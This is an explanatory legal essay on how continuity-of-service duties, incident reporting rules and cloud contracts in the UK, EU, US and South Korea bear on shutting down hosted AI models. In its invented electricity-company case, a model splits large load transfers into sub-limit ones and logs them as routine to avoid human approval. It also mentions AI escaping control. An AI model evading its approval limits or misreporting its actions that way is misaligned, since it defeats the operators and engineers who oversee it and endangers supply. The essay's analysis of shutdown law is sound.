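# Continuity-of-service duties and the power to shut down critical AI

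## Duties to keep a service running and powers to stop it

A continuity duty is a legal or contractual obligation to keep a service available, or to restore it quickly after an interruption. Electricity networks, hospitals, water companies and telephone carriers have long had such duties. Lawmakers call these essential services because their loss would seriously harm the public. Some of them now use AI systems for part of their work, and continuity duties are beginning to apply to those systems and the data centres that house them.

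A safety stop is a deliberate interruption or restriction of a working AI system because someone believes it is dangerous. A shutdown power is the legal authority to carry out a safety stop or to order someone else to do so. Legislators and journalists mostly say "kill switch", which properly means the mechanism, not the authority to use it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the idea to industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous.

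Duties to keep a service running can conflict with powers to stop it because of how companies sell AI. The developer, the company that builds the model, usually keeps the most capable models, called frontier models, in a data centre and answers customers' requests over the internet. An operator, such as a hospital or a grid company, uses those answers to deliver a service to the public. One decision by a developer can therefore interrupt thousands of operators at once, including some that the law requires to keep their services running.

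### Where a continuity duty comes from

Designation is the legal act, or the size test, that brings an organisation under critical-infrastructure duties. The United Kingdom's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 work this way. HSF Kramer's *NIS Directive and Regulations now in force* (2018) explains that they cover companies in electricity, oil and gas, transport, healthcare, water and digital infrastructure, with thresholds in a schedule and a separate authority for each sector. Under the part headed *Operators of essential services*, these companies must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" against incidents in their computer systems, "with a view to ensuring the continuity of those services". Because this is a duty to take precautions, a company that took sensible ones and lost service anyway has not obviously broken it.

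A company in a regulated industry needs a sector licence to trade, and it usually has to follow technical rules as well. For distributors, the companies that run Britain's local power lines, those rules include *The Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002*. A distributor must always do what is reasonably practicable to prevent any loss of supply "resulting from his own acts". This duty concerns the supply itself much more directly than the 2018 duty does, and its wording matters here because a safety stop is one of the distributor's own acts.

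Contracts create continuity duties between businesses, usually through a service-level agreement in which the supplier promises a percentage of uptime and the parties fix the compensation for missing it. Many AI customers have no such promise. Anthropic, an AI developer, offers its models "as available" in its *Commercial Terms of Service* and expressly declines to warrant uninterrupted use. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' briefings, most AI contracts do not guarantee full uptime and let the supplier suspend an unlawful service, usually without liability.

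General liability, the ordinary law of negligence, applies even without a contract. In *Digital Equipment Company Limited v. Hampshire County Council* (1997), a case in the English Court of Appeal, a fire brigade had turned off the sprinklers in a burning building, and the fire spread. *No duty owed to owner by attending and fighting fire* (O'Hanlon, 1997) reports that the judges held that a brigade owes the owner no duty of care merely by turning up and fighting the fire. It is liable, however, for extra damage from a danger that its own negligence created, unless it can show that the damage would have happened anyway. A developer that abruptly withdraws a model from a hospital is in a somewhat similar position. But the sprinklers belonged to the building's owner, whereas the model belongs to the developer, and it is unclear whether a court would extend the rule that far.

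### Who can stop an AI system

The developer has the most direct control. It can cut off one account, disable one capability or withdraw a model from everyone, but it cannot shut down copies that run on other people's hardware. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, gives this as the reason a shutdown by the developer might fail.

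The operator can disconnect its own systems from the model and switch to a fallback (whatever takes over after a safety stop), such as an older program or human staff. This protects only that operator, and many operators could not do it quickly. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a July 2026 report by the software company Kiteworks, which surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent (a model that acts on other systems by itself) in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company sells compliance tools, so it has some interest in reporting a large number, but even the forecast would leave most operators unable to act quickly.

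A regulator can order an AI service to stop, but the available laws were mostly written for other purposes. According to the Mondaq commentary, the US government used an export-control order in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users, so it disabled the models for everyone. EU authorities can in certain circumstances order the withdrawal of an AI system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which is still a bill, would give the US government an express power to order shutdowns.

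The data centre or its power supplier can stop a model without touching the software, but this is the bluntest method. Feldgoise and colleagues note that a physical intervention can affect anything from one chip to a whole building, and that wider interventions cause more collateral disruption. Physical intervention may also fail. Colgan and colleagues examined whether US officials could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped control, and concluded that neither federal nor state authorities could do so quickly and legally. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

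The proposed responses escalate from monitoring to action on the power grid, and the quick ones depend on private firms acting voluntarily. If the firms refuse, the realistic route in the United States is through the courts. Developers and data centres may be the only ones able to act in the first hours, so it matters a good deal what a willing firm stands to lose by doing so.

### How a duty weighs on a safety stop

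A continuity duty can forbid a shutdown, require permission or notice beforehand, penalise the shutdown afterwards, or require the service to be restored promptly. The British electricity rules contain elements of all four.

The opening words of the distributor's duty to avoid interruptions make it subject to a separate power to discontinue supply. The distributor may use that power for testing and any other purpose connected with its business, for as long as necessary "but no longer". The one ban applies when a distributor gives a customer a deadline to repair a faulty installation and the customer takes the dispute to the Secretary of State before the deadline passes. The distributor may not then carry out the threatened disconnection until the dispute is decided.

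The distributor must ordinarily give two days' written notice to everyone the cut is likely to affect. It can skip notice where it "considers it necessary" to prevent danger or make essential emergency repairs. A neighbouring rule lets it disconnect a single dangerous installation without warning if the disconnection "can be justified on grounds of safety". The emergency waiver depends on what the distributor thought at the time, whereas a disconnection under the neighbouring rule must be justifiable when someone examines it later. If a developer shut down a model on partial evidence and the alarm proved false, the shutdown might be lawful under the first wording and a breach under the second.

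The consequences of an interruption vary in severity. A distributor must notify the Secretary of State of any interruption that affects 20 megawatts of demand or more for three minutes or longer, which involves little beyond paperwork and scrutiny. A provider may also have to pay compensation under a service-level agreement, fines, or damages for negligence.

Restoration duties determine how long a stop can last. After a safety disconnection, the electricity distributor must reconnect the customer once the customer has made the required repairs or, if none are needed, as soon as reasonably practicable after the grounds for disconnection have ceased. Anthropic's terms are similar: after a suspension, the company will use reasonable efforts to resume service once the cause "is cured, where curable". In both cases the duty to restore begins only when the danger ends. That seems to suit wiring,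 because an electrician can test whether a circuit is sound. Nobody has a comparable test for a model that has misbehaved for unknown reasons, and a duty to restore service promptly may push a developer to declare the problem cured before understanding it.

Of these effects, outright prohibition is probably the rarest and cost after the event the most common. Continuity duties tend to require reasonable effort rather than a guaranteed result, which leaves room for emergencies. A flat ban would also oblige a company to keep a live wire energised while someone was touching it, so legislators in dangerous industries write exceptions early. And the duty often binds a different party from the one that would stop the AI. Electricity law can forbid a distributor to interrupt supply without requiring an AI developer in California to keep the distributor's software running. Costs can arise even when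 a stop was lawful or nobody had thought to forbid it, since designation can lead to penalties, a licence to enforcement, a contract to compensation and negligence to damages. This ranking is provisional, and later sections test it against infrastructure law, contracts, the interruptions of 2026 and the practice of other industries.

### Legal conflict and mere pressure

A true legal conflict exists when one party must both run a system and stop it. For example, a data-centre operator may have a statutory duty to keep a hospital's records online and then receive a lawful order to cut power to the building that holds them. The operator will break one rule or the other unless one of them overrides the other.

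Such cases are rarer than they first appear, because the people who draft rules and contracts tend to anticipate them. A single clause of the British regulations requires electrical equipment to be built and maintained so as to prevent both danger and interruption, and it qualifies both duties with "so far as is reasonably practicable". Contracts address the conflict more directly. When the export-control order reached Anthropic, its standard terms already let it suspend any service that the law prohibited, without liability for the customer's losses, so obeying the order did not breach those terms.

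Under pressure, unlike in a conflict, the party able to stop the service is legally free to do so, but it would pay for the stop, or the stop would harm others who owe duties of their own. Colgan and colleagues list a developer that is unwilling to act "because of commercial or legal concerns" among the ways the early responses could fail. Such legal concerns need not amount to a conflict. A lawyer's warning that two hundred customers might bring claims against the company would be enough to delay the stop by an afternoon.

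The distinction between conflict and pressure affects what a law can usefully do. When duties conflict, a law can set a rule about which one yields, often through an emergency exception, a clause that lets an organisation break a continuity duty when safety requires it. If the problem is pressure not to act, a law can reduce the consequences of acting. One option is a safe harbour, which protects anyone who acts in a way the law describes from penalties or lawsuits. A safe harbour doesn't help a hospital that relies on the service, though. The hospital needs a fallback that somebody has paid for in advance.

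### The electricity company

An invented case makes the positions easier to compare. A regional company in the north of England distributes electricity to 900,000 homes and businesses. It holds a licence and counts as an operator of essential services. For eighteen months it has used a hosted frontier model to rank faults, schedule repair crews and balance load between substations. Under its instructions, the model may make small load transfers by itself, but only a human engineer may make large ones.

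On a Thursday evening, the developer's monitoring staff find that on eleven occasions the model split a large transfer into small ones, each just under the limit, and logged them as routine. Nobody has lost power. The developer does not know why the model did this, or whether it does something similar for other customers. Forecasters expect a gale on Saturday. The company's fallback is its old scheduling program and a control desk of six engineers, which it estimates would clear storm faults at about half the usual speed.

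The developer's contract resembles Anthropic's standard terms, with one negotiated addition. The developer promises 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of outage in a thirty-day month, and refunds part of the fee if it falls short.

| Who owes | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity company | All reasonably practicable steps to avoid interruptions from its own acts | The homes and businesses it supplies |
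| Electricity company | Proportionate measures against failures in the computer systems it relies on | The public, under the supervision of its sector's authority |
| Developer | 99.9% uptime or a refund; reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension and to resume afterwards | Electricity company |
| Developer | Nothing by contract; possibly ordinary care not to create a new danger | Households |
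| Data centre | Power, cooling and connection under a hosting contract | Developer, and every other tenant in the building |

The developer can withdraw the model tonight. Its loss would be modest if it withdrew the model only from this customer, and rather larger if it withdrew it from all of them. It may also have to argue about whether the contract allows the suspension. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend service when there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". The developer's lawyers would call a disobedient model such a risk, but the company's lawyers could answer that the clause covers threats to the service and does not mention threats from it. The heaviest harm would fall on households in the path of the gale, to whom the developer owes almost nothing.

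The electricity company can disconnect the model itself, once the developer tells it what has happened. Its duties give it reasons both to disconnect the model and to leave it connected. Disconnecting would be the company's own act, and slower repairs would leave people without power for longer. Leaving the model connected means relying, in a storm, on a system that has hidden what it was doing, and an overloaded substation would also interrupt supply, possibly dangerously. The 2018 duty is no clearer, because keeping the model and removing it both create risks to the systems the service depends on.

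Timing makes a shutdown harder. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction, which may still go through after the AI agent that sent it is stopped. Similarly, if the model stops partway through a sequence of load transfers, one substation may be left carrying the load of two. The network is in a safe state, meaning the model can be halted without the halt itself causing harm, only when engineers have checked every transfer in progress. That would take the six engineers most of Friday.

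On Thursday night, the developer has the evidence but has not yet phoned the company, which has the duty to the public. A regulator with a shutdown power could settle who decides, but no regulator knows about the problem yet. The data centre could cut the power, but that would also take down its other tenants. The section on drafting a law covers what each of them should be allowed or required to do.

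## How critical-infrastructure law puts AI under continuity duties

Few critical-infrastructure laws mention AI. Legislators list the services they want to protect, such as electricity supply or cloud computing, and set a size test for each. An AI company has duties under these laws if it runs a listed service that meets the size test. It must take precautions against failure and report serious incidents, and a regulator can fine it for failing to do either.

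For example, a British bill that the House of Lords debated in July 2026 would regulate the buildings in which AI models run, and possibly some of the companies that run the models, although its text does not mention AI. In the debate, the Earl of Effingham complained for the Opposition that artificial intelligence "does not appear to feature in the legislation", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary debates.

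### Data centres as an essential service

The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would amend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported on 28 November that the Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords would take up the bill again on 7 December. At that point, the bill was close to becoming law. Both Houses have changed the text, so the final Act's wording may differ from the bill introduced in November 2025.

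Clause 4 makes designation automatic. A data centre that serves outside customers becomes an essential service if its rated IT load, the maximum power available to its computing equipment, is 1 megawatt or more. An enterprise data centre, which exists solely to serve the organisation that owns or manages it, qualifies at 10 megawatts. The operator does not have to be a British company. Data centres that house frontier models are far above both thresholds, so they qualify under either test.

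A data centre's size in megawatts doesn't show how much people depend on it. A very large one may only train new models, so an outage would delay the developer and harm nobody else, while a small one may keep three hospitals running. Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords, proposed letting Ofcom, the communications regulator, bring a data centre of any size into scope if an incident there would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. Her proposal appears in the UK Parliament's list of amendments for August 2026.

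The UK government cites accidents and attacks as its reasons for the change. *Data centres*, its factsheet updated in March 2026, describes how two data centres serving an NHS trust failed in the July 2022 heatwave, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. The trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. Ten operators earn 80% of the sector's revenue, so one failure can affect many customers. None of the examples is a deliberate interruption.

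Designated operators would have the same duty as electricity companies to take proportionate precautions aimed at continuity of service. Ministers will write the detailed requirements after the bill becomes law, and the data-centre duties will start only once those requirements are written. Ministers may also issue a code of practice. A regulator would have to take the code into account, but departing from it would not in itself be a breach.

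A law-firm briefing on Mondaq advises operators to rehearse their backups and to work out in advance what they can isolate and how quickly. That preparation would also help with a safety stop, because an operator that can isolate one tenant's servers does not have to cut power to the whole building.

Ofcom will supervise the data centres, with powers to demand information, enter premises, interview staff and direct interim security measures. The bill originally paired Ofcom with the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose department no longer exists. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the culture department now sponsors the bill and has proposed 64 amendments.

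Ministers would also gain the power to direct regulated companies when a threat to computer systems endangers national security. These directions would override other legal requirements, so a data centre ordered to disconnect a system could not use its continuity duty as a reason to refuse. The government has resisted a separate "kill switch" amendment aimed at AI.

### Where a model developer fits in the British bill

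A developer that rents computing power in someone else's building falls outside the data-centre clause but may come under the bill as a cloud provider. Clause 7 defines cloud computing as remote, on-demand access to a large shared pool of computing resources, which can include software. A company that sends requests to a hosted model is arguably buying such access, although one could object that it receives answers and does not access the resources themselves. Small companies are exempt, and the clause excludes systems that a business runs only for itself, but neither exception would cover a large developer with paying customers.

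Cloud providers already have duties under the 2018 regulations, including a duty to limit the impact of incidents with a view to continuity. Clause 8 would replace the reference to continuity with one to the security of the systems on which the provider relies. The continuity wording would remain for data centres, so a data centre's owner would have an express duty to aim at continuity, but the developer whose model runs there would not.

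The difference is smaller than it seems, because the 2018 regulations define security to include protecting a service's availability. But a regulator would still have less legal text to rely on if it wanted to criticise a developer for withdrawing its own model.

A developer that sells an AI agent to monitor or administer a customer's computers might count as a managed service provider, because Clause 9 covers anyone who manages a customer's IT systems under contract by connecting to them. The duties resemble those of a cloud provider. Clause 6 covers companies that remotely control electric cars, batteries and similar equipment with a combined capacity of 300 megawatts or more, as well as intermediaries that send the control signals and have authority to adjust them. A developer might also qualify under this clause if its hosted model chose and sent those signals.

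Finally, a regulator could designate a developer as a critical supplier only if the developer directly supplies the provider of an essential service. The regulator would have to find that an incident at the developer could disrupt that service and significantly affect the economy or daily life. It must also consider whether the provider could get the same thing elsewhere, and whether the provider's own duties already manage the risk.

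In the invented case of the northern electricity company, the company still has its old scheduling program and six engineers, which would count against designating the developer. If it had scrapped the program and let the engineers go, the argument for designation would be much stronger. Designation requires notice and consultation, so a regulator could not impose it on the night of an emergency. Ministers will set the duties in secondary legislation, the detailed rules they make under an Act, and until then nobody can tell whether the duties will include continuity.

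Ministers have since addressed AI more directly. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported an amendment, tabled on 19 October 2026, that would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. This suggests more reporting by AI companies, but not obviously a duty to keep models available.

### The European Union's outage thresholds

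According to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the British government added data centres and managed service providers to the bill to match the EU's NIS2 Directive. The EU adopted NIS2 in 2022, and member states apply it through national laws. It covers cloud and data-centre providers by name, alongside energy, health, transport and other sectors. Its preamble treats software delivered over the internet as a form of cloud computing, so the directive probably covers hosted AI models too.

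Article 21 of NIS2 requires every covered company to take business continuity measures, such as backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. A developer that counts as a cloud provider therefore has a more explicit continuity duty in the EU than it would under the British bill.

Companies must report any significant incident, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The directive defines "significant" loosely, in terms of severe disruption or considerable damage. For cloud providers, data centres and some other digital businesses, the European Commission set numerical thresholds in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690.

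| Service | Loss of availability that makes an incident significant |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Complete outage for more than 30 minutes |
| Cloud computing | Limited availability for more than an hour, affecting over 5% of the service's EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is fewer |
| Data centre | Complete outage of any length |
| Data centre | Limited availability for more than an hour |

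A provider must also report an incident that could cost it more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower, or that could kill someone.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which the EU adopted alongside NIS2, deals mainly with physical threats such as floods and sabotage. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the critical entities in eleven sectors. These entities must assess their risks, take measures to withstand and recover from disruption, and report significant disruptions, normally within 24 hours.

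The directive exempts digital infrastructure from these duties because NIS2 already covers it, and exempts banks because the EU has a separate regulation on financial resilience. It therefore places no new duty on a developer or cloud host, but it does on a power company or hospital, whose plans should cover the loss of any AI system its service depends on.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, explains that standalone cloud services generally fall outside the Act. The Act does cover remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A developer's phone app might therefore bring the model behind it into scope, but these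 rules would not oblige the developer to keep the model running.

### Whether a safety stop is a reportable incident

In the EU, an unscheduled safety stop almost certainly counts as an incident, and it becomes reportable once it passes the thresholds. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. It does not require an attacker or an accident. The 2024 regulation excludes scheduled interruptions and the planned consequences of scheduled maintenance. That exclusion would be largely pointless if a provider's decision to interrupt its own service could never be an incident.

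A developer's lawyers might argue that a safety stop falls within the exclusion. The regulation sets no minimum notice period, so the developer could announce a model's withdrawal one day ahead and call it scheduled. The preamble also mentions interruptions under a pre-determined contractual agreement, and most AI contracts contain a suspension clause. This seems a weak argument, since a clause that permits suspension in an emergency sets no schedule. The developer would also be risking a fine to avoid sending a report.

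Withdrawing one model out of several is harder to classify. Suppose a developer has 12 million users in the EU and withdraws a model that 700,000 of them use. Availability is limited because the other models still work. The threshold is 600,000 users, since 5 per cent of 12 million is less than 1 million. The withdrawal exceeds that threshold, so it becomes significant after an hour. If the developer moved those users to an older model at once, it could argue that the service was still fully available, but under the preamble a service is limited when some of its functions are missing.

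The British bill leads to a similar result. Clause 15 widens "incident" to include any event that has, or could have, an adverse effect on the operation or security of computer systems. Switching off a server has an adverse effect on its operation, whatever the reason. A data-centre operator that cut power to a large AI tenant would therefore probably have to notify Ofcom within 24 hours and send a full report within 72.

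If the developer withdrew the model but left the servers running, the data-centre operator would probably have nothing to report, because the space, power and cooling it sells would be unaffected. The developer might have to report as a cloud provider, depending on the number of users affected, the length of the interruption, the area it covered and any effect on the economy.

Other essential services have a narrower duty. An electricity company must report an incident only if it has affected the systems behind its service and the impact is significant or likely to become so. The northern electricity company could reasonably conclude that the split load transfers had no significant impact, because they had interrupted nobody's supply. If it then disconnected the model, and storm repairs took twice as long, it would probably have to report the disruption. The regulator might learn of the dangerous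 behaviour only because the company had acted on it.

Data centres have to report near misses, but they are unlikely to know what a tenant's model has been doing. Extending the near-miss rule to operators that let AI systems control equipment would close part of this gap.

Customers may also learn of an incident late. Cloud providers, managed service providers and data centres would have to notify customers likely to be harmed by an incident. According to Business Quarter, this duty follows the full report to the regulator. If the developer withdrew the model on Thursday evening, the full report would be due on Sunday evening. A developer that did only what the bill required could wait until after Saturday's gale to explain the withdrawal to the electricity company.

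### Reporting, fault and fines

Under NIS2, reporting an incident does not in itself increase the company's liability. The British bill's data-centre reporting rule, as introduced, has no equivalent provision, but it keeps the duty to report separate from the duty to take precautions. A regulator could fine an operator for poor precautions or a late report, but the interruption alone would not be a breach.

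This distinction matters because the fines are large. Under NIS2, member states must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important companies, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for others, whichever is higher in each case. According to the briefing on Mondaq, the British maximum is the greater of £17 million and 4% of worldwide turnover for serious failures, which include security and notification breaches, and the greater of £10 million and 2% for less serious ones.

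A company with a turnover of £10 billion could in principle face a £400 million fine for failing to report a lawful safety stop. Regulators would be unlikely to go that far, and the minister told the Lords that they must consider all the circumstances before setting a penalty. The bill would also let ministers make regulations with penalties of up to 10% of turnover.

After a safety stop, the regulator would probably ask what the company had done beforehand. An electricity company that disconnected a dangerous model and switched to a tested fallback would have a good answer. A company with no fallback might be in breach, and the breach would have begun before the model misbehaved. In this respect the continuity duty supports safety stops, by penalising the lack of preparation that makes them harmful.

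A report still gives the regulator a reason to investigate, and the regulator may decide to inform the public. Customers who receive the notice learn that they may have a claim. A developer with weak evidence of danger might therefore be tempted to restrict a model just enough to stay below the thresholds.

### Sector designation in the United States

American law approaches critical infrastructure by sector. Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001 as systems so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy has long recognised sixteen sectors, including energy, health care and information technology. Designation gives a sector a lead federal agency and formal channels for companies and officials to share information about threats, but it imposes almost no duty to stay online. The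 continuity duties that American companies do have come from sector regulators, licences and state law.

AI is not its own critical-infrastructure sector. *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the President to make it one. The proposed sector would include model developers, AI data centres, makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers. The group applies a four-part test from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which requires that the assets form a coherent sector, that their disruption be debilitating, that existing rules leave the risks poorly managed, and that designation bring a real benefit.

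The group's evidence that disruption would be debilitating is the least convincing part of its argument. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the Food and Drug Administration's use of AI to review drug applications. These examples show that AI is common, but the agency's reviewers could presumably continue without it, only more slowly. A better argument is that other sectors rely on models built by a handful of companies, so a flaw in one model can spread widely, though this is also a reason to want a quick way to shut that model down.

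Designating AI as critical infrastructure would not by itself make a safety stop unlawful. The group separately asks Congress for a power to set security baselines, and any enforceable duty would probably have to come from legislation of that kind. Designation could have a larger indirect effect, because the President would have to accept that AI's incapacity would be debilitating, and a company resisting a shutdown order would quote that finding in court.

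Incident reporting falls under a separate US statute, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which depends on detailed rules from CISA. The federal definition of an incident is narrower than the European one because it covers only events that jeopardise a system "without lawful authority". A developer that withdraws its own model normally has that authority, so a safety stop could be reportable in the EU but not in the United States.

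### South Korea's rules for large online services

South Korea regulates the stability of online services more directly. Since 2020, its Telecommunications Business Act has required the largest online service companies to take measures to keep their services stable. The duty applies to companies with at least 1 million average daily users in the country and at least 1% of national internet traffic, measured over the last three months of the previous year. The first companies listed, in 2021, were Google, Facebook, Netflix, Naver, Kakao and the streaming service Wavve.

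A standalone chatbot could easily pass the user test but fail the traffic test, because text uses far less data than video. No standalone chatbot was on the 2021 list. Voice, image and video features use far more data than text, so a popular chatbot could reach 1% of traffic later. The duty also falls on the company as a whole, so it arguably already covers the AI assistants that Google, Naver and Kakao offer.

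South Korea also extended its disaster-management rules for telephone and broadcasting companies to large data centres and online services. The change followed an October 2022 fire at a data centre that housed many of the servers of Kakao, the company behind the country's main messaging app. An online service qualifies with 10 million average daily users or 2% of national traffic, so a text-only chatbot could come under the rules through its number of users alone. The rules concern disaster planning and recovery, so a developer could still stop a dangerous model, but it would have to plan for restoring the service.

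### Which companies the duties bind

None of the laws described here imposes a continuity duty on a company merely for developing AI models. The company's duties depend on whether it is also a cloud provider, a data-centre owner or a supplier to a power company.

| Law | Model developer | Data centre or cloud host | Operator, such as a hospital or grid company |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bill: data centres | Only if it runs its own data centre | Yes, above the size thresholds | Only if it runs a large data centre |
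| UK bill: cloud and managed services | Probably, if it is large enough | Cloud hosts, yes | No |
| UK bill: critical suppliers | Only if a regulator designates it | Only for services the bill does not already regulate | No, it is the customer |
| UK 2018 regulations: essential services | No | A data centre only once the bill takes effect | Yes, including for AI systems its service relies on |
| NIS2 and Regulation 2024/2690 | Probably, as a cloud provider | Yes | NIS2 only, in listed sectors |
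| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | No | Exempt from the main duties | Yes, if its government has identified it |
| US sector designation | No uptime duty | No uptime duty | No uptime duty from designation itself |
| South Korean stability and disaster rules | Only with enough users or traffic | Large data centres, under the disaster rules | Not through its use of AI |

The host has the most certain duties, but it usually knows the least about how a model behaves. The developer knows the most, but it is unclear whether it has continuity duties in Britain. In the EU it probably does, though this is untested. The operator's duty covers whatever its service relies on, so a hospital that builds a model into its emergency department becomes responsible for the consequences if the model becomes unavailable. The hospital cannot keep the model available itself, but it can maintain a fallback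 or ask the developer to promise uptime in a contract.

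## Uptime promises, suspension clauses and government customers

A supplier that stops a model for safety reasons may owe the customer compensation under its service-level agreement. However, its suspension clause, which lists the reasons it may suspend a customer's service, may cancel that compensation. In the large suppliers' published terms, the suspension clause usually does cancel it, though with more gaps than one might expect.

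### What an uptime percentage measures

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts models from several developers on a service called Bedrock. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) commits AWS to "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep Bedrock available 99.9% of the time in each region each month. As in the electricity company's contract, that allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

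Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* promises 99.5% uptime for Google's Gemini models, which allows 216 minutes of downtime a month. For models that Google designates for shorter availability, it promises 95%, which allows 36 hours.

OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers 99.9% uptime to enterprise customers who buy capacity in advance, for at least 30 days at a time. The same page lists 99.5% for pay-as-you-go traffic, apparently for comparison rather than as a promise.

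These percentages are hard to compare because the suppliers count failures differently. AWS calculates the share of the customer's requests that succeeded in each five-minute interval, then averages those shares over the month. Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row. If a steady 4% of a hospital's requests failed all month, AWS would record 96% uptime and owe a credit, while Google would record no downtime.

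Both companies count only server errors. A web service attaches a numeric code to each reply. Codes in the 500s mean that the server failed, and codes in the 400s mean that something was wrong with the request, such as the customer asking for something that does not exist or that they have no permission to use. A supplier that deliberately withdrew a model could easily reply with a code in the 400s, and neither formula would count an error even though nobody could use the model. AWS's formula also covers only "models that are available on Amazon Bedrock", so a withdrawn model might be excluded from the calculation.

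### The credit for a 72-hour stop

A supplier that misses its uptime promise owes a credit, which is a percentage of the month's bill deducted from later bills. The published tiers are listed below, with the downtime each represents in a 30-day month.

| Downtime in the month | Uptime | AWS credit | Google Cloud credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 43.2 minutes | 99.9% or more | None | None |
| Up to 3.6 hours | 99.5% to 99.9% | 10% | None |
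| Up to 7.2 hours | 99.0% to 99.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Up to 36 hours | 95.0% to 99.0% | 25% | 25% |
| More than 36 hours | Below 95.0% | 100% | 50% |

A 72-hour safety stop in a 720-hour month leaves 90% uptime, which puts the customer in the bottom row. Suppose the invented northern electricity company normally pays £40,000 a month for usage. With only 27 days of use, its bill would be about £36,000. AWS's table would give it a credit of £36,000 and Google's a credit of £18,000. The credit could therefore cost the supplier several times as much as the roughly £4,000 of sales it would lose during the stop.

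To get the credit, Google's customers must send a request within 30 days, with log files that show the downtime. AWS allows until the end of the second billing cycle after the incident, but it asks for the availability in every affected five-minute interval and rejects requests that lack the required details.

AWS counts any interval in which a customer makes no requests as fully available, so a customer that switches quickly to a fallback can get a smaller credit, or none. The size of the credit is therefore only loosely related to the harm the customer suffered. An electricity company that switched to its old scheduling program after an hour, and stopped sending requests to the model, would have 12 failed intervals out of 8,640. Its uptime would be 99.86%, and its credit 10%. If it switched within 40 minutes, it would have eight failed intervals, 99.91% uptime and no credit. A company with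 no fallback, whose software kept sending requests that failed for three days, would get a 100% credit.

The credit tiers also create pressure to end a stop early. Under AWS's table, the credit on this bill would rise from about £9,500 to about £38,000 once the stop passed 36 hours, and further downtime would add nothing. A supplier still investigating on the second morning would therefore have a financial reason to declare the model safe before the 36-hour mark, but would no longer have that reason by the afternoon.

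### When a suspension cancels the credit

That calculation assumes that the credit is payable, and often it isn't. The customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June lets it suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. The customer gets no credits for any period of suspension. The service-level agreement also excludes suspensions under the customer agreement.

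These grounds fit a customer misusing a model. They fit less well when the model is at fault and AWS withdraws it from everyone, because the suspension clause refers to "your or an End User's use". AWS could reply that any use of a dangerous model might expose a third party to liability, and the wording is probably broad enough to support that reading.

AWS could also rely on a separate clause about discontinuing parts of the service. It normally gives 12 months' notice before discontinuing a material function, but it needn't do so in an emergency or to comply with the law. The clause doesn't mention credits. A customer would therefore have its best claim if AWS acted on its own suspicion, before any government or developer had told it to.

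The position is simpler if the developer withdraws its model from AWS or a government orders the shutdown. The service-level agreement excludes causes outside AWS's reasonable control, and AWS can end the customer agreement immediately if a technology partner leaves or changes the terms of supply. AWS can also end the agreement to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so an official's letter might be enough even if it had no legal force.

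Google's exclusions cover causes outside its control and customers' breaches of the agreement, but they do not mention a suspension by Google itself. If Google chose to stop one of its own Gemini models for three days, customers would still qualify for the 50% credit under the service-level agreement alone, provided that their requests failed with server errors. The main contract between Google and the customer might change that result.

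Developers that sell directly to customers also differ. Anthropic's standard terms promise no uptime, so there is no credit to cancel. They let the company suspend the service because of risk or legal prohibition, and also when one of its vendors cuts off its access or when providing the service would become materially more expensive. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses in these cases either.

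The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a narrower clause. It lets OpenAI suspend a customer for breaking the rules, to comply with the law, or to deal with a "Security Emergency", defined as *use* of the service that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, or liability. OpenAI must try to tailor the suspension narrowly, and to restore access once it has verified that the customer has "resolved the condition requiring suspension".

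This clause was evidently written for a customer who misbehaves, but the electricity company did nothing wrong. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that any use of such a model creates a credible risk of harm. The company could not resolve that condition, because the fault would lie in a model that only the developer can repair. The restoration clause therefore cannot sensibly be applied to this case.

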